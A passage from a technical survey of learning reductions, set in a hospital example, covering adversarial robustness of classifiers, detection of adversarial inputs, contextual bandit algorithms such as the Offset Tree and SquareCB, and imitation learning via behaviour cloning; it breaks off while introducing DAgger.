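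The corrigendum also withdrew the original paper's claim that certain losses are consistent, which it had inferred from showing that they work on each chart separately. This inference is valid in ordinary classification over all predictors, because a model can choose its score for each chart independently. Under attack, the loss on one chart depends on the scores of all the charts within the attacker's reach, and the best scores for neighbouring charts may conflict. Awasthi, Frank and colleagues (2021) found the error in *Calibration and Consistency of Adversarial Surrogate Losses*. They showed that for restricted classes, such as linear models and one-layer neural networks, many losses that pass the chart-by-chart test are not consistent without assumptions about the data.

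### How often convex losses fail

The counterexample is extreme, since the reading is useless and the adversary can move every patient to the same point. *Adversarial Consistency and the Uniqueness of the Adversarial Bayes Classifier* (Frank, 2024) shows that whether a distribution causes the failure depends on whether the classifier with the lowest robust risk is unique in a particular sense. Two optimal classifiers count as the same if every classifier that agrees with them wherever they agree with each other is also optimal. In the counterexample, "everyone will deteriorate" and "everyone is stable" are both optimal but agree nowhere, so they would count as the same only if every classifier were optimal. The model with tiny scores is not optimal, so the two count as different.

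Frank assumes that any set of zero volume, such as a single chart, has zero probability. Under this assumption, a convex loss that is consistent in ordinary classification is also consistent for robust risk on a given distribution if and only if the optimal robust classifier is unique in this sense.

Suppose a blood reading is normally distributed with a mean of 4 for stable patients and 6 for those who deteriorate, and the two groups are equally common and have the same spread. The optimal robust classifier is unique if and only if the attack distance, the most an adversary can change a reading, is less than 1, half the gap between the means. At a distance of 1, the adversary can make the two groups identical by raising every stable patient's reading by 1 and lowering every other patient's by 1. Convex losses are then no longer consistent, but no classifier could have a robust risk below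 50% anyway. If the two groups have the same mean but different spreads, the optimal robust classifier is unique at every attack distance.

These examples suggest that convex losses are often safe, but there is no general rule. Frank also describes a distribution for which uniqueness fails at every positive attack distance, even though the best ordinary classifier is unique. Researchers do not yet know which well-behaved distributions are free of this problem.

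Uniqueness guarantees that the robust regret goes to zero, but doesn't determine how fast. Frank's 2025 paper gives rates. In the simplest case, some classifier has a robust risk of zero, for example because the charts of the two groups are always more than twice the attack distance apart. A model's robust risk is then at most its surrogate regret divided by φ(0), which is 1 for hinge loss. This is because if a permitted change gives a patient's score the wrong sign, the worst-case loss for that patient is at least φ(0), so a model with many such patients cannot have a low average loss.

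That argument holds for any model and any distribution of patients, so the robust risk is at most the average worst-case loss divided by φ(0). A hospital that measures a worst-case hinge loss of 0.05 therefore knows that the robust risk is at most 5%. The counterexample has a hinge loss of about 1, so it does not contradict this bound on the risk. The bound on regret does fail under attack, and a hospital needs that bound when noise keeps the loss high. The hospital must also measure the true worst-case loss on new patients, and a search that misses the most harmful change will underestimate it.

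With noisy labels, a linear bound on robust regret still holds if the label probabilities stay away from 50% after the best possible attack. Suppose readings fall into a low band, where 25% of patients deteriorate, and a high band, where 75% do, and that the gap between the bands is at least twice the attack distance. An adversary then can't raise the best classifier's error by altering the readings. Frank's formula gives a factor of about 5.2 for hinge loss, so a surrogate regret of 0.01 means a robust regret of at most 0.052. The factor for convex losses grows without limit as the probabilities after the attack approach 50%.

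For the remaining distributions with a unique optimal classifier, Frank proves a more complicated bound that depends on how often the attack leaves the two labels almost equally likely. In the bell-curve example, this bound weakens as the attack distance approaches half the gap between the means, and fails when the distance reaches that point. It isn't known whether any of these bounds is the best possible. It also isn't known which properties of the genuine charts would ensure that labels stay clear under attack, so a hospital can't assume they will just because most of its patients have clear diagnoses.

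### Building a robust learner from an ordinary one

A hospital may already have a good learner that ignores tampering. Montasser, Hanneke and Srebro (2020), in *Reducing Adversarially Robust Learning to Non-Robust PAC Learning*, showed how to use such a learner as an oracle to produce a robust classifier. They assume that some classifier in the class C has zero robust risk, and that the learner can find an accurate classifier for any distribution of charts that some classifier in C labels perfectly.

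The reduction adds every permitted alteration of every training record to the dataset, with the record's original label, and then applies boosting. In each round, the learner receives a sample of the enlarged dataset, weighted towards earlier mistakes, and must return a classifier that errs on at most a third of the enlarged dataset by weight. After enough rounds, at least five ninths of the classifiers are right about each entry, so their majority vote is right about every permitted alteration of every training record. The number of rounds needed grows only with the logarithm of the enlarged dataset's size.

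The vote must also be right about new patients. Under a simple analysis, the number of training records needed grows with the number of alterations. Montasser and colleagues avoid this by running a second boosting procedure around the first. Each outer round selects a small set of original records and runs the inner procedure until its vote is right about all their alterations. The final classifier is a majority vote of a random sample of the outer rounds' classifiers, and the size of this sample does not depend on the number of alterations. One could therefore rebuild the final classifier from a fairly small number of original records. A classifier that is determined by a few records and is also right about all the others is unlikely to have succeeded by luck. The number of training records needed therefore does not depend on the number of alterations.

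The two nested procedures each take a logarithmic number of rounds, so the number of calls to the learner grows like the square of

log(number of records) + log(number of alterations per record).

Suppose a chart has 20 readings, and the adversary can raise or lower each one by a fixed amount or leave it alone, so each chart has 3²⁰, or about 3.5 billion, possible versions. With 1,000 records, the formula gives about 800 calls, ignoring constants. An earlier approach that Montasser and colleagues discuss needs a number of calls that grows slightly faster than the number of versions. Doubling the readings to 40 squares the number of versions but only about triples the calls in the new reduction.

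No reduction of this kind can avoid the logarithm altogether. Montasser and colleagues construct a learner that meets its specification but reveals as little as possible. Each time the reduction calls it, the learner returns a classifier that is accurate enough for the data it received, but is still wrong about a small fraction of the alterations that the previous classifier got wrong. If the learner may have an error of ε, the reduction needs at least

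log(number of alterations) / log(2/ε)

calls before the learner has to reveal the correct labels of all the alterations. With 3.5 billion alterations and an error of 10%, that is 8 calls. The true requirement lies somewhere between the logarithm and its square.

The safety guarantee survives Montasser and colleagues' reduction only if base error is measured in a demanding way. The learner must succeed on weighted mixtures of altered charts, many of which no real patient would produce. A learner that does well on real charts by exploiting their regularities may fail on these. The reduction also requires access to the learner, not just to a single trained classifier, because a classifier may have low ordinary error and still be wrong about some version of every chart.

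#### What the hospital must know about the attack

The reduction can be slow even if it makes few calls. In its basic form, it has to list every alteration of every training record, and 3.5 trillion charts would be hard for any computer to store. Drawing random alterations with specified weights would avoid the list, but the hospital would need an efficient way to draw them. Montasser and colleagues cite evidence that no efficient general method exists. Bubeck and colleagues found a problem that is easy to learn in the ordinary sense but, under standard assumptions about computational difficulty, intractable to learn robustly.

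In practice, the hospital is more likely to have an attack program, which takes a classifier and a record and either finds an alteration that fools the classifier or reports that none exists. Adversarial training uses an approximate version of such a program. If the hospital has only this program, an ordinary learner may not be enough. Montasser and colleagues give an example in which any reduction must call the attack program about as many times as there are possible alterations.

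The difficulty disappears if the base learner has the stronger guarantee of making at most M mistakes on any sequence of charts that some member of C labels correctly. The hospital runs the attack program on its records one at a time. Whenever the program finds an alteration that fools the current classifier, the learner updates on it as a new example. This can happen at most M times, so eventually a classifier goes through a long run of records without being fooled, which is strong evidence that its robust risk is low.

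The procedure needs at most 2(M/ε) log(M/δ) records, and the same number of calls to the attack program, to reach a robust risk of ε with probability 1 − δ. For example, suppose the correct rule is "will deteriorate if any of these findings is present", and the learner must work out which of 20 possible findings belong on the list. A known online learner makes at most 20 mistakes on any sequence of records, so M = 20. With ε and δ both at 5%, about 4,800 records are enough to turn that bound into a guarantee about worst-case inputs, however many ways the adversary has to alter a chart.

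Both procedures assume that some classifier in C has zero robust risk. This is a form of realizability, and a hospital's noisy records rarely satisfy it. Montasser and colleagues mention two ways to extend the method to noisy data. One has a running time exponential in the complexity of the learner's class, and the other brings back the dependence on the number of alterations.

The guarantee also covers only the alterations the hospital specified. A classifier trained to withstand shifts of 2% may fail at 3%. For some attacks, such as rewriting a doctor's note without changing its meaning, nobody can write down the full set of alterations.

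### Detecting altered inputs instead of classifying them

If it is hard to classify altered charts correctly, the hospital might try to detect them and pass them to a nurse. Tramèr (2022), in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them*, proved that detection is not much easier than correct classification when computing time is unlimited, contrary to what many researchers expected.

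Here, a detector is a classifier that can also answer "reject". It is robust at distance d for a patient if it gives the correct label for the patient's genuine chart and, for every altered chart within distance d, gives either the correct label or "reject". The requirement on genuine charts excludes detectors that reject everything.

Tramèr uses such a detector to build a classifier that never rejects and withstands attacks at distance d/2. The classifier first runs the detector on a chart and uses the detector's label if it accepts the chart. If the detector rejects the chart, the classifier searches all charts within d/2 of it for one that the detector accepts, and uses that chart's label. If it finds none, it guesses.

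Suppose a patient's true reading is 50, the detector is robust for this patient at a distance of 4, and an adversary has changed the reading to 52. If the detector rejects 52, the classifier searches between 50 and 54 for a reading the detector accepts. At least one exists, because the detector accepts the true reading of 50. If the search stops at another accepted reading, such as 53.5, the label is still correct, because every reading in the range is within 4 of the true one and the detector correctly labels every reading it accepts within that distance.

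The general proof uses the triangle inequality. The altered chart is at most d/2 from the genuine one, and the chart the search finds is at most d/2 from the altered one, so the found chart is at most d from the genuine one. The classifier can therefore fail at distance d/2 only for patients for whom the detector fails at distance d. For example, a detector that fails for 10% of patients at a distance of 4 gives a classifier with a robust risk of at most 10% at a distance of 2. In terms of the test for survival, f(r) = r, but the guarantee covers only half the distance.

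Tramèr also proves the converse. Given a classifier that is robust at distance d/2, the detector rejects a chart if the classifier labels any chart within d/2 of it differently. Suppose an adversary moves a patient's chart by d and the detector accepts the altered chart with a wrong label. The classifier must then give that wrong label to every chart within d/2 of the altered one, including the chart halfway back to the original. The halfway chart is d/2 from the original, so the classifier was not robust for this patient.

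Building a detector from a classifier can reduce accuracy on genuine charts. If the classifier has an ordinary error of 5% and a robust risk of 30%, the detector may fail on up to 30% of genuine charts, because it rejects those that lie too close to a boundary. A classifier built from a detector is at least as accurate on genuine charts as the detector was.

Neither construction needs further training data, but both need an exhaustive search around each chart. When the detector is a neural network, this search is an intractable optimisation problem, so the hospital could not use the classifier in practice. Tramèr proposes the result mainly as a check on published claims. He thinks the evidence suggests that a shortage of data limits robust classifiers more than a shortage of computing power does. On CIFAR-10, for example, adversarially trained classifiers already reach 100% robust accuracy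 on the training photographs but make errors on new ones. If a detector implies a far more robust classifier trained on the same data, either the detector is an unrecognised breakthrough or its reported figures are wrong.

#### An audit of published detectors

Tramèr applied this check to 14 published detectors. He used each detector's reported error rates to calculate how accurate a classifier built from it would be at half the distance, then compared that accuracy with that of the best robust classifiers at the time. For 12 of the 14, the implied accuracy was higher, often by a wide margin. The table gives six of the results. The changes it lists are limits on how far the adversary may shift each pixel's brightness, on a scale from 0 to 255. ImageNet is a much larger collection of photographs than CIFAR-10.

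| Dataset | Change the detector reportedly handled | Implied accuracy at half that change | Best robust classifier at half that change |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 4 | at least 96% | 85% |
| CIFAR-10 | 8 | at least 66% | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | at least 81% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10 | 26 | at least 80% | 44% |
| ImageNet | 2 | at least 30% | 55% |
| ImageNet | 10 | at least 76% | 30% |

The CIFAR-10 detector for changes of 8 and the ImageNet detector for changes of 2 are the exceptions. Passing the check shows only that a detector's reported results are not implausibly good, not that the detector works.

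One detector for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, reportedly withstood changes larger than the average distance between an image and the nearest image of a different digit. An adversary allowed to make changes that large can replace a 3 with an 8, and no detector can recognise a genuine-looking 8 as an altered 3.

Most of the inflated figures came from weak tests. Researchers usually showed that their detector caught a fixed set of known attacks, then treated this as evidence about all attacks. But an adversary who knows how the detector works can design a change to the input that fools both the classifier and the detector. Other researchers later broke many of these detectors this way.

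Results for certified defences, which come with a proof of robustness for each input, fit the theorem closely. The certified classifier that Tramèr examined had a robust accuracy of 39% for changes of up to 4, and the certified detector had 37% for changes of up to 8. At twice those distances, the classifier had 33% and the detector had 32%.

Robust classifiers have improved since the audit. In 2024, Bartoldson and colleagues reached 74% accuracy on CIFAR-10 for changes of up to 8, when the best ordinary accuracy was close to 100%. They projected that accuracy would level off at about 90% with further scaling, roughly how well people did on the altered images. The most ambitious detectors in the table, those for changes of 20 and 26, still imply classifiers that would beat the 2024 result. Those classifiers would be at least 80% accurate for changes of 10 and 13, and therefore at least as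 accurate for the smaller changes of 8.

For a hospital with unlimited computing power, the theorem implies that adding a "refer to a nurse" option would at most double the size of the changes that the system withstands. With realistic computing power, a detector may still be worth having, because nobody knows how to carry out the search that would turn it into a classifier. The theorem applies only when the measure of distance obeys the triangle inequality. Tramèr notes that this excludes the usual measure for stickers and other patches on an image, which is the number of adjoining pixels they cover.

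### Error-correcting codes as a defence

Tramèr's construction resembles a standard result about error-correcting codes, which add redundancy to a message so that the receiver can repair damage. A code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many, by choosing the valid message closest to the one received. In 2019, Verma and Swami proposed using such codes more directly, and trained neural networks with output codes, which identify each label by a pattern of yes-or-no answers. An adversary would then have to change many outputs at once to change the label.

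In a code with 32 outputs where any two patterns differ in 16 places, the system can choose a wrong label only if at least 8 outputs are wrong. If an attack made each output wrong independently with a probability of 5%, 8 or more would be wrong for about one patient in 7,000.

But the errors an adversary causes are not independent, because all 32 outputs depend on the same chart. The adversary looks for a single change to the chart that makes the necessary combination of outputs wrong at once. The same average error of 5% could mean that 8 outputs are wrong for one patient in five and none are wrong for the rest, and the adversary could then succeed with 20% of patients. In 2020, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues re-evaluated the defence with attacks designed specifically for it, and most of its apparent robustness disappeared.

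The code preserves robustness if the individual classifiers are robust. The factor of 4 in the ordinary guarantee for output codes also holds for altered charts, so the robust risk of the whole system is at most four times the average robust risk of its classifiers. If that average is 2%, the adversary can cause errors for at most 8% of patients. If it is 25% or more, which can easily happen with ordinary training, the bound is at least 100% and guarantees nothing.

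## Choosing actions with partial feedback: contextual bandits from classification and regression

The reductions so far assume that each past record contains the right answer. In a contextual bandit problem, the hospital sees only the outcome of the treatment it gave, and the missing outcomes create a new way for a guarantee to fail.

Suppose treatment A succeeds for 60% of patients and treatment B for 80%. A hospital tries each on five patients, and by bad luck B succeeds only twice. A regression model fitted to these records predicts a success rate of 40% for B. If the hospital always gives the treatment with the higher prediction, it may never give B again. The model's predictions for A then become almost perfect, so it does very well on new records, but the hospital loses 0.2 successes per patient on average for as long as it operates. To avoid this, the hospital has to explore by sometimes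 giving the treatment that looks worse.

### Learning from past decisions

A hospital can use its records of past decisions to estimate how well a different policy would have done, if it knows the probability p(a) with which it gave each treatment a. The method, inverse-probability weighting, keeps only the records in which the patient received the treatment that the new policy would have chosen. It multiplies the reward in each one by 1/p(a), adds up the results and divides by the total number of records, including those it dropped. If the hospital gave treatment B to one patient in 100, each patient on B who is kept counts as 100 patients. The estimate is right on average, provided p(a) is above zero for every treatment that the new policy would choose.

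The estimate can also be very noisy. In the next table, the hospital uses 10,000 records to estimate the success rate of a policy that gives everyone B. The true rate is 50%.

| Probability of giving B | Records that count | Weight of each | Standard error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| 10% | 1,000 | 10 | 0.022 |
| 1% | 100 | 100 | 0.071 |

The variance per record is 0.5/p − 0.25, so it grows roughly in proportion to 1/p. With p at 1%, the hospital would need about 660,000 records to match the precision of the first row. A hospital that has not yet collected its data can avoid this by planning how it explores. *The Sample Complexity of Multiclass and Sparse Contextual Bandits* (2026) describes an algorithm that first computes an exploration strategy that gives the weighted estimates low variance.

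The same weights turn the search for a good policy into weighted classification. Each record becomes an example whose label is the treatment given and whose weight is r/p(a), where r is the reward, between 0 and 1. The classifier that correctly labels the largest share of the total weight is the policy with the highest estimated reward. *The Offset Tree for Learning with Partial Labels* (Beygelzimer and Langford, 2008) analyses a version that removes the weights with Costing and then uses all-pairs to reduce the result to binary classification. With k treatments, its policy regret is at most k(k − 1) times the binary regret, or 90 times for ten treatments.

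### The Offset Tree

Beygelzimer and Langford improve on this factor by also learning from failures. With two treatments, they count a reward below 1/2 as evidence for the treatment the hospital did not give. Each patient becomes an example with weight |r − 1/2|/p(a). Suppose the hospital gives A with probability 0.8. A patient on A with a reward of 0.9 becomes an example labelled A with weight 0.4/0.8 = 0.5, and a patient on A with a reward of 0.2 becomes an example labelled B with weight 0.3/0.8 = 0.375.

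On average, dividing by p(a) cancels the probability of giving the treatment. The expected weight in favour of A minus the expected weight in favour of B therefore equals the difference between their expected rewards, so a classification mistake loses exactly as much expected reward as giving the wrong treatment. The average weight is at most 1, so the policy regret is at most the binary regret. Without subtracting 1/2, the bound would be twice as large.

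For more than two treatments, the Offset Tree arranges these comparisons as a knockout tournament, like the filter tree. Summing the regret of all k − 1 matches shows that the policy regret is at most k − 1 times the binary regret.

No reduction to binary classification can have a smaller factor. To prove this, Beygelzimer and Langford consider k equally common kinds of patient, each of which responds to exactly one of k treatments, and a hospital that chose past treatments at random. With ten treatments, 90% of the records show a failure. The proof constructs an oracle that is always right on the examples the reduction generates from failures but may be wrong on the rest, so its binary regret is at most 0.1. The oracle's answers contain no information about which treatment suits which patient, so the resulting policy is wrong 90% of the time, and its regret is at least nine times the binary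 regret.

The error-correcting tournament, which needs full feedback, multiplies binary regret by at most 5.5 for any number of labels. With partial feedback, this factor must grow with the number of actions. For 1,000 actions it is 999, so even a binary regret of 0.001 gives a bound of 0.999, which guarantees almost nothing. The factor is larger still for sequences of decisions. A straightforward extension of the Offset Tree to five steps with ten treatments each has a factor of 10⁵.

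A simpler approach is to predict each treatment's reward by regression and choose the treatment with the highest prediction. Its regret bound is √(2k × squared-loss regret), as for one-against-all. Beygelzimer and Langford compared the methods on 13 datasets, revealing the reward of only one choice per example. They tried two kinds of regression learner, with a separate regressor for each choice, and the Offset Tree had a lower error than each of them on 12 datasets. It beat weighted classification on only seven. However, *Beyond UCB* (Foster and Rakhlin, 2020) cites two later studies, both from 2018, in which a regression-based algorithm typically outperformed algorithms based on classification.

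### SquareCB: exploring in proportion to the predictions

Foster and Rakhlin's own reduction, SquareCB, uses regression and also decides how to explore. It assumes realizability, which here means that the class F searched by the regression oracle contains the function that gives every treatment's true expected reward for every chart. For each patient, the algorithm takes four steps:

1. The oracle predicts the reward of each of the K treatments.
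2. The algorithm finds the treatment with the highest prediction, the leader, and calculates how far each other prediction falls short of it. This is the treatment's gap.
3. It gives each of the other treatments the probability 1/(K + γ × gap), and gives the leader the remaining probability.
4. It draws a treatment at random using these probabilities, and the oracle updates on the observed reward.

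The number γ controls how strongly the algorithm favours the leader. Let R be the oracle's regression regret, its total squared loss over T rounds minus that of the best function in F. If γ is √(KT/R), the cumulative regret of the treatment choices is of order √(KTR).

Suppose K is 10, T is 1,000,000 and R is 20, and that an oracle can achieve this R for a class of about 22,000 candidate functions. Then γ is about 707 and the regret is on the order of 14,000, which averages to 1.4% of the maximum reward per patient. The next table shows how often the algorithm gives a treatment whose predicted gap stays constant.

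| Predicted gap | Probability | Expected uses in a million rounds | Predicted reward lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 100,000 | 0 |
| 0.01 | 5.9% | 58,600 | 590 |
| 0.1 | 1.2% | 12,400 | 1,240 |
| 0.5 | 0.28% | 2,750 | 1,380 |
| 1 | 0.14% | 1,390 | 1,390 |

The worse a treatment looks, the less often the hospital gives it, and the predicted loss from any one treatment stays below 1/γ per patient, or about 1,410 in total.

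### Why underestimated actions recover

The proof considers one patient at a time. Foster and Rakhlin show that, whatever the true rewards are,

expected regret ≤ 2K/γ + (γ/4) × expected squared error,

where the error is the difference between the predicted and true expected reward of the treatment given.

Giving treatments with lower predictions reduces the reward by less than 1/γ for each one, so by less than K/γ in total. The hospital may also lose reward because it overestimates the treatments it gives. An overestimate of e reduces the reward by at most e, which is never more than 1/γ + γe²/4, so this loss is bounded by a multiple of the squared error plus a small term.

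Underestimating the best treatment is more dangerous, because the hospital rarely gives that treatment and so rarely observes the error. If the hospital gives it with probability p, an underestimate of e adds only pe² to the expected squared error. The same inequality then leaves a remainder of 1/(γp), which is large when p is small. But p is 1/(K + γ × gap), so the remainder equals K/γ + gap. The gap cancels because the best treatment's true reward exceeds the leader's prediction by only e − gap.

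For example, suppose the best treatment succeeds 80% of the time but is predicted to succeed 30% of the time, while the leader is correctly predicted to succeed 60% of the time. The gap is 0.3, so the hospital gives the best treatment to about one patient in 222. Each time it does, the oracle incurs an expected excess squared loss of 0.5² = 0.25. Because the total excess loss is at most 20, the mistake can last for about 18,000 patients on average, losing roughly 3,600 successes. A hospital that always followed the leader might never discover the mistake.

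Summing the inequality over all rounds gives an expected regret of at most 2KT/γ + γR/4, which is about 32,000 in the example. With a slightly smaller γ, Foster and Rakhlin's theorem also guarantees with 95% probability that the regret is at most about 105,000, or 10.5% per patient. The figure of 14,000 therefore describes how the regret scales, and the guaranteed bound is several times larger.

### Average regret survives, but a ban on bad actions does not

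SquareCB passes the test for survival when "failure" means average regret. If the oracle's average regression regret is r and there are K actions, the average regret of the chosen actions is at most a constant times √(Kr), once the number of rounds T is large enough to make the allowance for bad luck small. This bound is continuous in r and equals zero when r is zero.

The reduction does not preserve a guarantee never to take an action known to be bad. In the example, about 2,750 patients still receive a treatment that the oracle always predicts to be worse by 0.5, even if that prediction is exactly right. The hospital sets γ using a bound on regression regret known before the trial, so accurate predictions during the trial do not stop the exploration.

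Clear differences between treatments do not remove the need to explore either. Foster and Rakhlin prove that for some classes, any algorithm can have an expected regret of at least √T/16, even if the best treatment beats the others by 0.25 for every patient and the rewards have no noise.

If the hospital already knows that a treatment is dangerous for a patient, it can remove that treatment before the algorithm chooses. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits* (Foster, Gentile and colleagues, 2021) analyses a version of the problem in which the available actions can change between rounds, and measures regret against the best available action. Removing treatments this way doesn't help with dangers the hospital has yet to discover, which matter most if a single use can do irreparable harm. *A Simple Reduction Scheme for Constrained Contextual Bandits with Adversarial Contexts* (2026)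 extends SquareCB to problems with cost limits.

### Using an ordinary regression learner

SquareCB needs an online oracle, which must predict well on any sequence of patients and treatments, even one shaped by the oracle's own earlier predictions. Efficient online oracles exist only for some classes of function. Most regression software instead fits a function to a batch of records, and its guarantees assume that the records are drawn independently from one distribution.

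Simchi-Levi and Xu (2020), in *Bypassing the Monster*, showed that such an offline oracle is enough. Their algorithm, FALCON, computes its probabilities with SquareCB's formula, but refits the predictor only at the start of each epoch and increases γ with each epoch. If the epochs double in length, a million patients require about 20 fits. If the hospital knows T in advance, five epochs are enough, and the first four end after about 2,000, 63,000, 356,000 and 843,000 patients. For a finite class, the regret is of order √(KT log|F|), about the same as for SquareCB with the best online oracle.

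The proof cannot treat each patient separately, because the fitted predictor is reliable only for treatments that earlier epochs gave often enough. It therefore depends on coverage. For any policy, the average inverse-probability weight is at most

K + γ × (average predicted gap of the policy's choices).

If K is 10 and γ is 707, this is 10.7 for a policy whose choices have an average gap of 0.001, and 364 for one with an average gap of 0.5. So we can use the records to evaluate promising policies precisely, but bad ones only roughly. Simchi-Levi and Xu prove by induction over the epochs that this is enough to keep regret low. In exchange, they assume that all patients come from one fixed population, whereas SquareCB's guarantee holds even if an adversary chooses the patients.

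*Taming the Monster Every Context* (Qin and Zhang, 2026) generalises FALCON and partly relaxes this assumption. If a changing population makes some patients up to A times as common as in a reference population, the paper's regret bound grows by a factor of A^(3/2), or about 2.8 when A is 2. The analysis also allows for an adversary who falsifies some of the observed rewards. With ten treatments and 22,000 candidate functions, falsifying 100 rewards out of a million roughly triples the bound, ignoring constants.

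Their analysis also bounds the regret for each chart, which they suggest could help guarantee the quality of treatment for every patient. But the bound for a chart depends on the predictor's error on that chart, and an offline oracle guarantees only a low average error, so a rare type of patient could still receive poor treatment.

All these bounds grow with the square root of the number of actions. With 10,000 actions and the other figures unchanged, SquareCB's regret would be on the order of 450,000 over a million rounds. *Interactive Machine Learning* (Zhu, 2023) avoids this dependence by assuming that rewards have a linear structure or by using an easier benchmark, the best policy that spreads its choices over at least a given share of the actions. If that share is 1%, the 10,000 in the bound becomes 100, and the regret falls to about 45,000.

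### When no function in the class is right

Realizability is a strong assumption. A linear model, for example, cannot represent a drug that helps at moderate blood pressure and harms at both extremes, however much data the hospital collects. Suppose the best function in F is wrong by up to ε for some charts and treatments. Over T rounds, these errors can add about ε²T to the oracle's total squared error. With R + ε²T in place of R, the regret formula becomes

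√(KT(R + ε²T)) ≤ √(KTR) + ε√K × T.

Foster and Rakhlin prove a bound of this form, up to constants. The last term grows linearly in T, so the average regret no longer goes to zero. The next table gives both terms per patient for ten treatments, with ε = 0.01 and still with R = 20.

| Patients | Regret from learning | Regret from the wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 14% | 3.2% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.4% | 3.2% |
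| 100,000,000 | 0.14% | 3.2% |

The hospital also has to keep exploring, because the theorem's setting limits γ to at most √(2K)/ε, or about 447, however large T is. A treatment with a predicted gap of 0.5 therefore always goes to at least 0.43% of patients. If the model is exactly right, γ can grow with T and this share shrinks towards zero.

A better algorithm cannot remove the linear term in general. Foster and colleagues cite a lower bound for linear models with d features, in which this term is of order ε√d per round. They do, however, replace the largest error in the term with an average one. If the model is exact for 99% of patients and off by 0.1 for the rest, the largest error is 0.1 but the root-mean-square error is 0.01, so the linear term is ten times smaller.

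They also remove the need to know ε in advance. The hospital has no obvious way to estimate ε, because it depends on the rewards of treatments that patients did not receive. They run several copies of the algorithm, each tuned for a different value of ε, and a master algorithm learns which copy to follow. *Adapting to Misspecification in Contextual Bandits with Offline Regression Oracles* (Krishnamurthy, Hadad and Athey, 2021) gives an algorithm that doesn't need a master. It returns to a safe policy when there is evidence that the wrong model is increasing regret.

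### Recent attempts to relax realizability

New work still often assumes realizability, as *Vanilla Policy Optimization Is Both Optimal and Differentially Private* (2026) does in its first assumption. Other recent papers use a weaker condition. *No-Regret Linear Bandits under Gap-Adjusted Misspecification* (2025) allows larger model errors for worse actions but requires accuracy near the best one, and average regret still goes to zero. Errors about clearly inferior treatments do little harm if they never make those treatments look best.

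*An Improved Algorithm for Adversarial Linear Contextual Bandits via Reduction* (2025) reduces a contextual problem to a simpler linear bandit problem. The oracle that solves the simpler problem must tolerate feedback that deviates slightly from the linear model. If it does, regret on the original problem grows only like √T, ignoring logarithmic factors.

*Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation under Misspecification* (Hong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studies bandits with a penalty for moving away from a reference policy, as in the training of language models on human feedback. Its regret bound contains a term proportional to ζ²T, where ζ is the largest model error and T is the number of rounds. This term is still linear in T, but with an error of 0.01 over a million rounds it is 100, ignoring constants, compared with 10,000 for a term proportional to ζT.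 The improvement applies to regret on the penalised objective, and the algorithm needs ζ as an input.

An algorithm can also do without a reward model and compete only with the best policy in a chosen class. This removes the linear term, but Simchi-Levi and Xu point out that the best policy in the class may be poor, like the best cut-off rule for the middle ward.

*Fast Best-in-Class Regret for Contextual Bandits* (Girard, Bibaut and colleagues, 2025) takes this approach using inverse-probability weights. To control the variance, its algorithm caps the weights (at about 16 after a million rounds in the simplest case) and penalises policies whose estimates are noisy. It therefore favours policies that the existing records cover well. In the best case, the regret grows like (log T)². Ignoring constants, that is about 190 for a million rounds, compared with 1,000 for √T. This rate requires any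 policy with nearly the best reward to choose actions with nearly the same probabilities as the best policy.

Girard and colleagues suggest meeting such conditions with policies that always keep some randomness. In one of their examples, every policy must give each of two treatments with at least a minimum probability. If that minimum is 1%, even the best policy in the class gives the worse treatment to 10,000 patients in a million, and none of those choices count as regret.

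*Near-Optimal Regret for Oracle-Efficient Adversarial Contextual Bandits* (Banihashem and Hajiaghayi, 2026) also allows an adversary to fix the losses before the first round. Its algorithm has regret of order √(KT log N) against the best of N policies, up to a further logarithmic factor. Earlier methods using an optimisation oracle had bounds that grew like T^(2/3). The learner needs to be able to draw sample charts from the patient population, and it needs an oracle that solves cost-sensitive classification exactly, which is computationally intractable for many policy classes, even simple ones.

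## Sequences of decisions: imitation and reinforcement learning from supervised learning

In a contextual bandit problem, the treatment one patient receives does not affect which patient arrives next. But in a course of treatment, each decision affects what the patient's chart shows when the next decision is made. A policy that makes few errors in situations produced by someone else's decisions may therefore make more in situations produced by its own.

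### Copying an expert

Behaviour cloning is the simplest reduction from imitation learning to classification. The hospital collects an experienced physician's records, treats each chart as an input and the physician's decision as its label, and trains a classifier, which it uses as the policy.

Ross and Bagnell (2010) showed in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the mistakes of such a policy can compound, so that the loss grows with the square of the horizon H. Sokolov (2018) presents their three-state example in *Behavioral Cloning*. In a hospital version, each episode has 100 steps, the two treatments are A and B, and every wrong treatment adds 1 to the loss. Giving A to a new patient makes them stable, and B then keeps them stable. Giving B to a new patient causes a complication, which lasts until somebody gives A.

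| State | Physician's choice | Clone's choice | Share of the physician's records |
|---|---|---|---|
| New | A | A for 90% of patients, B for 10% | 1% |
| Stable | B | B | 99% |
| Complication | A | B | 0% |

On the physician's records, the clone is wrong 10% of the time on 1% of the steps, so its error rate e is 0.001. When the clone treats patients itself, 90% of them receive no wrong treatment and 10% receive 100 in a row, so the average loss is 10. In general, the clone makes a mistake on the first step with probability eH, and that mistake leads to a loss of H, so the expected loss is eH². The clone cannot learn to treat the complication from the physician's records, because the physician never lets one happen.

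The loss cannot be larger than this. Until its first mistake, the clone gets the same charts as the physician would, so the probability that the first mistake is at step t is at most the clone's error rate at step t on the physician's records. These error rates add up to eH over the episode, and a mistake adds at most H to the loss. With an error rate of 1% instead of 0.1%, the bound is 100, the largest possible loss.

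The same growth occurs when a classifier labels a sequence and uses its own previous label as input at each step. Sokolov works through an example from Kääriäinen in which all the correct labels in a sequence are the same. The classifier repeats the previous label, except that with probability e it switches to the other label. With e at 0.001, it makes an expected 0.1 mistakes per 100 labels if it is always given the correct previous label. If it uses its own output instead, one switch makes every label wrong until the next switch, and the expected number of mistakes per 100 labels rises to about 4.7.

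Calibration also fails to carry over. Suppose the hospital uses the clone's probabilities to forecast what the physician would do. On the physician's records, these forecasts are off by 0.1 on 1% of the steps, so the calibration error is 0.001. On the clone's own patients, the forecasts are also wrong at every step of a complication, and the calibration error rises to 0.1.

### Asking the expert about the learner's own cases

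Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2011), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed collecting the missing records. Their algorithm, DAgger (short for dataset aggregation), works as follows:

1. The physician treats some patients, and the hospital trains a first policy on the records.
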